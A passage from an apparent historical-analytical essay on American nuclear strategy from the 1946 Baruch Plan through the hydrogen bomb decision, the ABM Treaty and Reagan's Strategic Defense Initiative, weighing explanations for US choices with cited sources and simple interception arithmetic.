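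Under the plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, which had no set date. Acheson's committee left open how long American factories would keep making bombs. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants pointed out that if the arrangement broke down during the transition, the United States would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

### Why Moscow refused

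Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. They would work out supervision afterwards, punish violators under their own laws and keep the veto. *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, describes a deadlock in which Washington wanted controls before it gave up any bombs and Moscow wanted the ban first.

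Each government's plan would have disarmed or exposed the other side first. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made this point to Truman in July 1946, in a criticism that Zaidi and Dafoe quote. Wallace wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. A survey of Soviet mines and plants would also have given American bombers a target list when American planners badly needed one.

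Stalin probably would not have accepted better terms either. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, as the historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In November 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for international inspection, but only within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. One of his scientific advisers had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given up building the bomb.

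On 31 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based on the American plan. The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet veto made impossible.

### Was the offer sincere?

On the favourable reading, the United States offered to give up the most powerful weapon in the world. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes the plan as an attempt to prevent an arms race and eliminate the bomb, with a guarantee that the United States would give up its whole stockpile once no other state could build a bomb.

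The sceptical reading is that Washington designed the Baruch Plan to carry little risk for the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in the order of the stages, since the United States could collect information about Soviet resources and then abandon the process before giving up anything important. They cite one historian's suggestion that Baruch intended the plan as propaganda.

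Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Americans behind the Baruch Plan had different intentions. The consultants believed their scheme could work. Baruch was at best weakly committed, and he and his team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to remain dominant for decades without one. Truman's interest early in 1946 faded by the middle of the year, as he came to see Soviet policy as aggressive. From then on, American officials negotiated mainly to make sure Moscow took the blame. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" and argue that better diplomacy would not have saved the plan, because the two governments distrusted each other, Stalin wanted a bomb, and no inspection could have satisfied Washington without alarming Moscow.

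Congress also limited what Truman could offer. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a House subcommittee, reports that the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee promised to confirm Baruch without a hearing after Baruch assured the senators in writing that there would be no disclosures without safeguards. The Senate might have blocked a more generous plan before Truman could offer it to Stalin.

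Nobody can know whether Truman would have handed over the bombs if Stalin had agreed. But a country risks little by proposing a plan that preserves its lead until every other stage is complete, so the proposal is weak evidence that the country was willing to lose that lead.

### What the monopoly could have done in a war

The American stockpile was tiny for most of this period. The table gives figures that the US government has since declassified and notes the forces available to use the weapons.

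| Year | Bombs | Forces and plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Rapid demobilisation begins |
| 1946 | 9 | The Strategic Air Command, the bomber force for atomic war, forms in March |
| 1947 | 13 | It has 22 aircraft able to carry atomic bombs |
| 1948 | 50 | A war plan calls for 34 bombs on 24 Soviet cities |
| 1949 | 170 | The Soviet Union tests a bomb in August |
| 1950 | 299 | The Korean War begins in June |

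*In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994) gives about 100 bombs for the end of 1948. The stockpile was growing fast enough that year for both figures to be right.

Hardly anyone knew how many bombs the country had. In January 1946 a military planning committee assumed that the air force had 196 bombs, when the country had about seven, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. Truman was visibly shocked when Lilienthal gave him the true figure in 1947.

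Using the bombs would also have been slow. The 1948 model took a crew of 39 more than two days to assemble, Njolstad reports, and a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, held all the bombs until the president ordered their release. Some targets were so far away that B-29 crews would have had to fly one-way missions, according to Battle. The air force listed some 4,000 industrial targets in the Soviet Union, but its information was often out of date, and crews might not have found their targets.

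In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the bombing could kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but they did not expect it to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe.

Official opinion had changed little a year later, though the stockpile was much larger. In April 1950 Truman's advisers completed *NSC 68*, a secret review of national strategy (FAS has the chapter on atomic weapons). They believed the United States could deliver a serious blow but doubted that even complete success would make Moscow seek terms or keep Soviet troops out of Western Europe. The monopoly was therefore never a decisive advantage. It might have won a long war, but only after the Soviet army had occupied the countries the United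 States was trying to protect.

### The case for attacking first

Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. Zaidi and Dafoe name the air force generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured using force to keep the bomb from Moscow. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have the United States bomb its atomic plants. Even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, called for the United States to threaten war. A listener remembered Russell reasoning that war between the two powers was inevitable and would be far worse once both had the bomb.

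Preventive war became a more popular idea after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, suggested in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war "to compel co-operation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Days later Truman said in a broadcast that preventive war was a weapon of dictators, and the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites.

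Military weakness is enough to explain why Truman did not attack the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The United States had few bombs, poor intelligence about Soviet atomic plants and a shrunken army. Wu records that the army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946. An attack would also have endangered American allies, because Soviet troops would have responded by invading Western Europe. Many officials also saw no urgency. General Leslie Groves, the wartime head of the Manhattan Project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he believed that the United States and its allies could control most of the world's good uranium.

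These reasons make it hard to tell how much moral objections mattered. NSC-68 said the country could go to war only in reaction to aggression "so clear and compelling" that an overwhelming majority of Americans would accept it. But the United States could not win a quick war, so it gave up little by ruling one out.

President Eisenhower considered preventive war while the United States held a large nuclear lead, and he rejected it. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 120, few of which could reach American cities. In a note to his Secretary of State that September, Eisenhower wondered whether an endless arms race might leave the country with a duty to start the war at the best moment. In June 1954 he told a group of officers to imagine winning, and then having to deal with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. At a press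 conference that August he said he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war, and his National Security Council formally rejected the idea soon afterwards.

Presidents remained restrained even after the military odds had improved greatly, which suggests that something besides weakness was holding them back. Moral objections were probably part of the reason. Eisenhower also cited the danger to allies and the uselessness of victory, and by then the Soviet Union could have destroyed several European capitals in retaliation.

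### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb. An American aircraft picked up radioactive debris a few days later, and Truman announced the test in September.

The test revived interest in the hydrogen bomb, which physicists had discussed since 1942 and called the "super". It would use an ordinary atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to fuse light ones, and its power had no obvious upper limit. Nobody yet knew how to make one work, but Edward Teller, its main advocate, thought it could be a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

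The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, under Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members who met in late October all said no. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, but they wanted the country to make more atomic bombs instead, including small ones for the battlefield. They disagreed about whether to give up the hydrogen bomb for good.

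Six members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that the United States should never build the hydrogen bomb. They argued that a weapon with no limit on its power could serve mainly to kill civilians and might become "a weapon of genocide". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they thought the American stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply.

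The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger moral language, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a wider pledge not to develop hydrogen bombs, which they wanted the president to invite other countries to join. The pledge would in effect be a mutual test ban that needed no inspectors, because developing a hydrogen bomb required a test, which other countries would probably detect from abroad.

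The Atomic Energy Commission itself opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb by three votes to two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have such a weapon if the United States did not. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed Truman to go ahead, and in November another senator revealed on television that the secret debate was taking place. Truman referred the question to Lilienthal, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson and Acheson, who was by then Secretary of State. The three met him for seven minutes on 31 January 1950. Lilienthal began to explain his doubts, but by his account Truman cut him short and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. When they said yes, Truman replied that the country had no choice.

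That day Truman ordered work to continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In March he approved a faster programme and preparations for production, after Britain had arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for passing secrets from Los Alamos to Moscow.

NSC-68, finished in April 1950, states most clearly what officials expected from the hydrogen bomb. It warned that the risk of Soviet pressure or an attack would be "greatly increased" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first. If the United States got it first, it should be able to put more pressure on Moscow "for the time being". NSC-68 gave more weight to the danger of a Soviet lead than to the benefits of an American one, which it expected to be temporary.

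They also thought the hydrogen bomb made international control harder, because it would multiply the damage a given amount of bomb material could do. A government that hid a little of its stock from inspectors might then gain a decisive advantage.

Teller's original design turned out not to work. In early 1951 he and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, and the United States tested it on 1 November 1952. The explosion released about ten megatons, some 700 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, but the device was far too bulky to use as a weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb of about 400 kilotons that got part of its energy from fusion. It first tested a design comparable to the American one in November 1955, the date Zaidi and Dafoe use for the Soviet hydrogen bomb.

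### Whether Washington missed a chance for restraint

Truman never asked Moscow about a ban on the hydrogen bomb. He had a second opportunity in 1952, when a State Department panel under Oppenheimer suggested postponing the first hydrogen bomb test so that the next president could seek an agreement. Senior officials rejected the idea, and the test went ahead three days before the presidential election.

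Herbert York, a former director of a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. Two weeks after its first hydrogen test, the United States exploded an ordinary atomic bomb of 500 kilotons, more powerful than the Soviet test of 1953. York reasoned that if the Soviet Union had raced while the United States held back, the Americans would have detected the Soviet test and could have caught up before the Soviet lead mattered.

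Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have achieved nothing. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin and his police chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken an American pause for a trick or a sign of weakness.

York and Sakharov could both be right, since York considers what the United States would have risked by proposing a ban, while Sakharov considers whether Moscow would have kept one. Together, their arguments suggest that an offer would have risked little but had little chance of success while Stalin lived. York had the benefit of hindsight, though. In January 1950, American officials had just underestimated Soviet physicists by years, and under a test ban they would have learned of a Soviet hydrogen bomb only when it exploded.

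### Which explanation fits

The years from 1945 to 1948 do not fit the advantage view well. A government bent on superiority could have used its monopoly to build a large arsenal before any other country had a bomb, but Truman held military spending down. For the 1950 budget year, Battle writes, the armed services asked for $29 billion and Truman refused to go above $15 billion, partly because he feared that the appearance of rearmament would provoke Moscow. Defenders of the advantage view can reply that officials expected to stay ahead for years anyway. Most officials did expect that, but this explanation implies that confidence in the lead slowed the race.

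The failure of the Baruch Plan fits the bargain view closely. As Coe and Vaynman's model predicts, a deal was impossible because the inspections one side needed would have exposed the other to attack, which is why Zaidi and Dafoe cite their theory. The 1950 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb is harder for the bargain view to explain. A test ban would have revealed few secrets, since each side could have watched for the other's tests from outside, yet Washington never explored one. Defenders of the bargain view can fairly reply that a test ban alone would have left secret laboratory work unchecked, but officials never held the talks in which they would have had to weigh that risk.

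The timing of the spending supports the domestic view. Truman did not formally approve NSC-68, which called for a large military buildup, until the autumn of 1950, after war had broken out in Korea. According to Njolstad, Truman ordered increases in the production of bomb material in late 1949, October 1950 and January 1952, and the stockpile passed 1,000 bombs by the end of 1952. Rivalry between the services helped give the bombs new tasks, such as stopping Soviet armies on the battlefield. But alarm at home does not fully explain the buildup. The Joint Chiefs had asked for the first increase before the Soviet test, and Eisenhower, a Republican who wanted to cut military spending, relied on nuclear weapons even more than Truman had.

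After 1949 American planners also made it their bombers' first priority to destroy Soviet aircraft and bases that could be used for an atomic attack. The advantage view predicts this early form of damage limitation from a country that is about to become vulnerable. The hydrogen bomb decision fits the advantage view too, except that Truman did not wait for evidence of an advantage. He asked his advisers whether the Russians could build the weapon, and their answer settled the matter before anyone had shown that it would work or would give the United States a lasting lead.

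## Air and missile defence up to the 1972 treaty limiting it

In the 1950s the United States spent billions of dollars protecting its cities from Soviet bombers, but in 1972 it signed a treaty that left them open to Soviet missiles. If the country will not stay vulnerable when it could defend itself, its leaders must have believed in 1972 that they could not defend it. Most of them did believe they could not stop a Soviet attack, but they were much less sure that they could not stop a Chinese one.

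### The defence against bombers

The air defence of the 1950s began with lines of radars across Canada. The northernmost, the Distant Early Warning Line, began operating in 1957 and ran from Alaska through the Arctic. Radars closer to the targets fed a computer network called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment). Its computers, housed in more than twenty concrete blockhouses, combined radar reports into tracks and worked out where fighters should fly to meet each bomber. Estimates of SAGE's cost range from $4 billion to $12 billion in the dollars of the day. The air force kept more than a thousand interceptor aircraft, and the army ringed cities and bases with Nike anti-aircraft missiles, some of them nuclear-armed.

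In 1951 General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, wrote that even with many more fighters and guns, the United States could hope to shoot down at most 30 per cent of the aircraft in a strong attack. In the Second World War that rate would have been a great success, because a force that loses a tenth of its bombers on every raid has lost half of them after seven raids. But a bomber with a nuclear weapon has to reach its target only once. If the defence stopped 70 of 100 bombers, the other 30 could still destroy 30 cities.

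The Soviet Union spent more on air defence than the United States did, with poor results. In the secret *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* of late 1966, McNamara recorded the general view in Washington that about 85 per cent of American bombers would get through. He thought Moscow had wasted most of the money.

Long-range missiles made the American air defence system obsolete before it was finished. The first SAGE centre opened in 1958, the year after the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile. No fighter could catch a warhead falling from space, and missiles could wreck the above-ground blockhouses before any bombers arrived.

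So the government bought a defence that it knew would let many attackers through, which suggests that it wanted more protection than was feasible. But the radars were worth having even if they saved no city, because early warning gave American bombers time to take off and retaliate.

### The arithmetic of interception

Suppose an interceptor destroys its target with probability $p$. If the defence fires $k$ interceptors at each warhead, and one failure does not make another more likely, the share of warheads that gets through is

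$$(1-p)^k$$

If each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of hitting ($p = 0.7$) and the defence fires four at each warhead ($k = 4$), a warhead has a $0.3^4$, or 0.81 per cent, chance of getting through. Against 1,000 warheads, the defence needs 4,000 interceptors and lets about eight warheads through. An interceptor that hits seven times in ten does not sound hard to build, and although eight warheads could still kill millions of people, that is far better than a thousand getting through.

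The result depends on the enemy doing nothing to counter the defence and on interceptors failing independently of one another. The table below starts from the same 4,000 interceptors and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Warheads that get through |
|---|---|
| Four interceptors at each of 1,000 warheads | 8 |
| Nine convincing decoys fly with each warhead, and the defence fires one interceptor at each of 4,000 objects | 720 |
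| There is a one-in-ten chance of a fault that disables the whole system | Either 8 or 1,000; about 107 on average |
| The attacker doubles its force to 2,000 warheads | 180 |
| The interceptors sit evenly around 50 cities, and the attacker aims 100 warheads at each of ten | 440 |

Decoys work because a light balloon travels as fast as a warhead in space and can look the same on radar. Air resistance separates light decoys from warheads during re-entry, but by then the defence has only seconds left.

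Shared failures are harder to find, since tests of single interceptors don't reveal them. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere leaves a region that radar cannot penetrate, and the defenders' own nuclear-armed interceptors could create one too. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many explosions the Soviet Union would need to blind the American radars. He worried even more about the software, which had to anticipate every eventuality, because programming SAGE to handle only bombers had already been hard and expensive. Firing eight interceptors at each warhead would almost eliminate ordinary misses but would not reduce the one-in-ten chance of losing everything to a shared failure.

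In the last row, the attacker gains by choosing which cities to attack. Short-range interceptors can protect only the cities near them, so 3,200 of the 4,000 never fire because they are near cities that aren't attacked.

In symbols, the cost-exchange ratio is

$$R=\frac{m\,c_d}{c_a}$$

where $m$ is the number of extra interceptors needed to cancel one more warhead, $c_d$ is the cost of each interceptor with its share of the radars, and $c_a$ is the cost of the warhead. Above 1, the attacker wins a spending race between equally rich rivals. The number $m$ can be larger than it looks. When the attacker goes from 1,000 warheads to 2,000, four shots at each would let 16 through. To hold the number at eight, the defence must fire five at most of them, which takes about 9,400 interceptors in all, or 5.4 new ones for every new warhead. The defender then breaks even only if an interceptor costs less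 than a fifth as much as a warhead. Putting several warheads on one missile, as both superpowers later did, makes each warhead cheaper and the defender's position worse.

### Nike-Zeus and Nike-X

The army began work on Nike-Zeus, its first interceptor against long-range missiles, in the 1955 budget year. It spent only $12.2 million on research in the first three years. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, research spending rose to $66 million for 1958 and $237 million for 1959.

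In the autumn of 1959 the army asked to build the Zeus system around 35 areas for $13–14 billion. It planned to fire three interceptors at each incoming missile. The interceptor was slow, so crews would have to launch it while the target was still in space, before the atmosphere had separated warheads from decoys. The system's radars turned mechanically and could follow only a few objects at once, so a large attack would swamp them. President Eisenhower refused to start production until tests had shown that Zeus worked. All but one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff backed him, and Congress agreed. McNamara later wrote that if the army had got its way, most of the system would have had to be torn out almost before it was ready.

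The replacement, Nike-X, dealt with the worst of these faults. Its radars steered their beams electronically and could track many objects at once. Sprint, an interceptor that could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, would launch only after the air had filtered out the lighter decoys. A second interceptor, Spartan, would attack warheads in space more than 400 nautical miles away. Both would carry nuclear warheads. By late 1966 Sprint had flown six times, with one complete success, two partial successes and three failures, and Spartan was still being designed.

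Scientists inside the government had doubts even about a defence against China, which had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) includes a 1965 report in which a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee recommended against deployment. The panel thought that a cheaper system could do as well, that China might rely on submarines or cruise missiles instead, and that the United States could destroy China's few missiles on the ground.

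### McNamara's numbers

In his 1966 paper to President Johnson, McNamara set aside the technical doubts and asked whether the country should build a defence for its cities, assuming it would work. His staff estimated how many Americans would die if a war in 1976 began with a Soviet first strike.

| American programme | Investment | Deaths if Moscow does not react | Deaths if Moscow adds missiles |
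|---|---|---|---|
| No missile defence | None | 100 million | – |
| Light defence of 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Heavier defence of 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The defence was estimated to save at least 85 million lives, but a Soviet reaction would cancel most of that gain. McNamara assumed the Soviet Union would add 200 missiles in response to the light system and 650 in response to the heavier one. He also expected the cost to rise far above the estimates, to $40 billion over ten years, because cities without protection would demand it.

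People usually remember the argument as one about price, but McNamara's own figures did not always favour the Soviet Union. They depended on how many Americans Moscow thought it must be able to kill to deter an attack. If 22 million was enough, the United States would have to spend $4 for every Soviet dollar. At 44 million the two sides would spend equally, and at 66 million the United States would spend only 60 cents. The National Academies, by contrast, describe the Soviet responses as much less costly than the American defence.

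Those thresholds run from 10 to 30 per cent of a population of 220 million. If Soviet planners used McNamara's own standard of 20 to 25 per cent, the cost-exchange ratio was between 0.8 and 1, slightly in the defender's favour. If those figures exclude the overruns of 50 to 100 per cent that McNamara expected, the ratio rises to between 1.2 and 2, in the attacker's favour. A defence against the Soviet Union was therefore poor value, though not absurdly so. McNamara was persuaded instead by his "virtual certainty" that Moscow would pay whatever it took to keep its deterrent.

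### Why Johnson built a thin system anyway

In 1966 the United States came under pressure to build a missile defence. The Soviet Union was installing interceptors around Moscow, the Joint Chiefs wanted an American system, and Congress voted about $168 million that the administration had not requested towards production. Supporters feared losing a race. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1967) argued that even a moderately effective Soviet defence would give the Soviet Union a military and political advantage for a significant time.

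As a compromise, McNamara recommended a light system costing about $4 billion, rather than a defence of cities against the Soviet Union. The light system would guard against China, accidental launches and nuclear blackmail, and protect some American missile silos. He also wanted talks with Moscow on limiting defences. He made his case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey in June 1967. The National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. Many Soviet officials still thought it obvious that defending people was good.

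McNamara's speech that September was odd as a result. He spent most of it explaining why a heavy missile defence would be futile and warned of a "mad momentum" in nuclear weapons, then ended by announcing a thin defence against China, soon known as Sentinel. Halperin (2011), in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, calls the speech the most puzzling event in the story and looks to bureaucratic and domestic politics for an explanation. An expert at RAND told *Time* that the decision was really diplomatic and gave Washington a card it had been "missing".

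### The suburbs and the Senate

Sentinel would have put nuclear-armed interceptors at fifteen sites, ten of them near large cities, according to Brookings' *Defending America*. People who lived nearby opposed the plan because they thought the missiles would make them a target. Some also feared an accident. Time's *The ABM* reported that the physicist David Inglis took that risk seriously, while Hans Bethe, a leading critic of missile defence, did not.

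President Nixon took office in January 1969 and renamed the system Safeguard that spring. He moved the first sites away from cities to fields of Minuteman missiles, the main American land-based force, in North Dakota and Montana. Government papers in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) show that he took longer to give up defending cities than Brookings suggests. He planned twelve sites, which together would have given the country a thin defence against China and accidental launches.

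That August the Senate split 50–50 over the first two sites, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in their favour. Opponents doubted that such a complex system would work and feared a new arms race.

Nixon's own advisers were giving him similar warnings in private. Safeguard used components meant for defending cities, and around the start of 1970 the science panel reported that the system would only slightly increase the number of Minuteman missiles that survived an attack. An aide to Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, warned that critics could call it "virtually worthless". In April 1970 scientists at Bell Laboratories, Safeguard's main contractor, said that the system could not tell warheads from decoys. Nixon wrote on the memo about this that he suspected their real worry was public relations. By January 1971 Kissinger's staff had calculated that four sites would save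 about ten Minuteman missiles against the worst Soviet threat they expected in 1979.

### How the two sides reached a treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks opened in November 1969. By then Soviet leaders had changed their minds about defences. The CIA reported in 1970 that they had scaled back their own system, probably because they had recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it.

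In April 1970 the United States proposed that each side defend only its capital. Burr thinks Kissinger may have expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped him get Congress to approve more Safeguard sites. The Soviet delegation liked the idea. This embarrassed the administration, because the sites it was building were in North Dakota and Montana, and Congress did not want to pay for one in Washington.

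American negotiators tried to recover during much of 1971 by proposing four American sites to one Soviet site, then three to one, then two to one. In August Kissinger admitted to Harold Brown, a member of the delegation, that he had "no military rationale" for the missile-field sites, but he had asked Congress for them and thought they put pressure on Moscow.

The following April the two delegations went skiing in Lapland. On the flight back an American official and two Soviet ones sketched a deal in which each side would defend its capital and one missile field. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972, together with a five-year freeze on the number of long-range missile launchers. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

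| Subject | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
| Area defended | The capital and one missile field, each site within a circle of 150 km radius | A defence of the whole country |
| Interceptors | 100 at each site | Launchers that reload automatically; interceptors with several warheads |
| Basing | Fixed sites on land | Developing, testing or deploying systems at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles |
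| Radars | A limited capability at each site; early-warning radars on the country's edge that face outwards | Giving air-defence radars and missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles |
| New technology, such as lasers | Research, and development of fixed land-based systems | Deploying it in place of interceptors, launchers or radars unless both sides agree |
| Checking | Satellites and other national means; a joint commission for disputes | Interfering with the other side's means of checking |

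The treaty had no end date. Either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests.

The 1974 protocol cut each side to one site. The Soviet Union kept its defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its defence of the missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to NTI, a nuclear security organisation, the Soviet Union could still switch to defending a missile field, and the United States to defending its capital.

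The Grand Forks site opened in October 1975. Less than two months later Congress voted to close it, which wrote off more than $20 billion in 2001 prices. Burr says this was the first time Congress had ended a nuclear weapons programme on its own initiative, and that President Ford's administration wanted to keep the site. Brookings says the administration accepted the closure because Soviet missiles could easily have overwhelmed a single site.

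### Why Nixon signed

Nixon had several possible reasons to sign the 1972 treaty. Missile defence worked badly and was expensive, Congress did not want to pay for it, and a treaty might restrain Soviet programmes. Safeguard, the American missile defence system, may also have been little more than a bargaining chip. The order of events helps to separate these motives.

Doubts about the technology came well before trouble in Congress. Eisenhower turned down Zeus when the Senate was offering the army extra money, and McNamara argued against defending cities from a Soviet attack in the same year that Congress voted funds he had not requested. Hostility in Congress therefore cannot explain why three presidents in a row refused to build a heavy missile defence, which is strong evidence against a purely domestic account. Price alone is also a weak explanation. The University of Toronto's *U.S. Department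 of Defense Press Release* summarises McNamara's 1967 speech as saying that money was not the issue.

Congress mattered much more under Nixon, as the Pentagon's changes of position show most clearly. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. *The Purposes of Arms Control* traces how their position shifted. In early 1969 they wanted all twelve sites. That autumn, after the Senate's tied vote, they turned to strict limits that would hold the Soviet Union to what Congress would allow the United States. In the summer of 1970, when the Senate seemed willing to fund more sites around missile fields, they began to regret the American offer and pushed for four American sites to one Soviet site. The technology had barely changed in the meantime. Laird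 and Packard kept revising their terms to match the mood of the Senate, which they would not have done if they had given up on missile defence as hopeless or dangerous.

Officials also wanted to restrain Moscow, but they described this aim differently in public and in private. In June 1972 Kissinger told members of Congress that limiting defences would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive weapons. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, gave more weight to the risk that Soviet defences might stop American missiles. The notes conceded that full Safeguard could not get through Congress "under any circumstances", and pointed out that the missile freeze interrupted Soviet programmes but not American ones. They added that if the Soviet threat grew, the United States could leave the treaty, having gained time to develop a better defence of its silos. The notes were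 talking points for selling the agreements, so they probably exaggerate how favourable the terms were. The Soviet Union may also never have been going to build the defences that officials feared. In *Long Road to Reykjavik*, McNamara later called his assumption that Moscow would extend its system across the whole country "perhaps incorrect".

The administration wanted Safeguard as a bargaining chip, which explains why it kept asking for money for a system that its own advisers thought nearly useless. In January 1970 the State Department warned that if Congress rejected the next phase, the Soviet incentive to limit defences might shrink "almost to the vanishing point". But Nixon would not offer to trade all of Safeguard for the Soviet system around Moscow, which he should have been glad to do if it had been only a chip. His chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, wanted to propose that trade in the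 summer of 1971 and reported that Soviet officials were interested. Nixon told him to drop it, saying that a complete ban did not fit what the two governments had already agreed to negotiate.

In May 1969, Kissinger wrote to Nixon that a ban on missile defences was "probably not in our interest" because it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. He thought the scale of that retaliation would probably affect a president's resolve in a crisis. This private reasoning is very close to what the advantage view predicts.

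The ban on future weapons fits the advantage view less well. The American side insisted on covering lasers and other systems that nobody had yet built, and the Soviet delegation resisted until January 1972. The Joint Chiefs also objected, because the United States expected to lead in this field, but Nixon overruled them in August 1971. He protected research on land-based lasers, however, and told his negotiators not to discuss the subject in detail in case they revealed American interest in it. Kissinger also thought such weapons would not matter until the 1980s, so the sacrifice looked distant. Even so, a government that wanted only to wait for better technology had little reason to ask for this clause.

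Much of the bargain view is right. By 1972 leaders on both sides doubted that they could escape retaliation, and satellites could watch for the large radars that any nationwide system would need. But the Pentagon preferred a treaty that was harder to verify than a total ban, which would have outlawed testing and made cheating easier to spot. Laird and Packard accepted a greater risk of Soviet cheating so that the United States could keep testing interceptors.

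The strongest evidence against the defence claim concerns China. McNamara estimated in 1966 that an attack by 75 Chinese missiles would kill 10 million Americans without the light system and 1 million with it, and he recommended building it. The treaty banned it along with every other nationwide defence, so the United States gave up protection that its Secretary of Defense had thought feasible and worth the money. How much it gave up is open to dispute, because the scientists doubted that the system could cope with even simple decoys, and Congress had stopped funding the defence of anything beyond the missile fields. The danger was also not immediate, since China did not deploy a missile that could reach the United States until 1980.

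## Missile defence since 1972, from Reagan's programme to Golden Dome

After Congress closed the Grand Forks site, American work on missile defence hardly went beyond research. President Reagan revived it on 23 March 1983, when he called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States has since left the treaty, installed interceptors in Alaska and California, and started work on a national shield called Golden Dome. The defence claim can explain this return to missile defence only if defence had become feasible in the meantime.

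### A promise ahead of the evidence

Missile defence took up only about a fifth of Reagan's speech, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Star Wars Speech* (2004). Most of the rest concerned the growth of Soviet missile forces. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than thirty years, but he wanted the country to stop depending on that threat.

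After the speech, according to a Department of Defense summary, Reagan had more than 50 scientists and engineers assess whether his goal was achievable and plan the research. A government that was waiting for a workable defence would have ordered the assessment before the speech.

Reagan had some grounds for hope. Computers, infrared sensors and electronics had improved since the 1960s, so an interceptor might now destroy a warhead by hitting it, without a nuclear explosion. According to CSIS's *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, the first success came in June 1984, after three failures in 1983, when an army interceptor hit a dummy warhead about 100 miles up. Engineers had heated the target to make it easier to find, which congressional auditors later called reasonable for an early demonstration. The army judged the interceptor too heavy and too expensive to deploy.

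Domestic politics also favoured the programme. A campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals was attracting wide support in 1983, and according to the Center for History and New Media, Reagan's "dream" drew many Americans away from that campaign.

### What the Strategic Defense Initiative proposed

The Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was a plan to attack missiles at several points in their flight. The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when its engines burn brightly and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. One hit then can destroy ten warheads. But an interceptor on American soil is too far away to arrive in time, so the programme looked at weapons in orbit, including lasers, particle beams, electromagnetic guns and small rockets.

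Beam weapons were the furthest from working. In 1987 an American Physical Society study group reported that every candidate needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before it deserved serious consideration. The group thought that even reaching an informed decision about such weapons would take a decade or more of research.

The Pentagon therefore planned its first phase around rockets. The design it approved in 1987 had about 1,000 ground-based interceptors and hundreds of satellites, each carrying ten more. Dick Cheney, Secretary of Defense under the first President Bush, said the aim was to stop 40 per cent of the first wave of Soviet missiles and half of the SS-18s, the heaviest ones. That would have made a Soviet first strike harder to plan, but it would have fallen far short of making nuclear weapons obsolete.

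### Nitze's criteria

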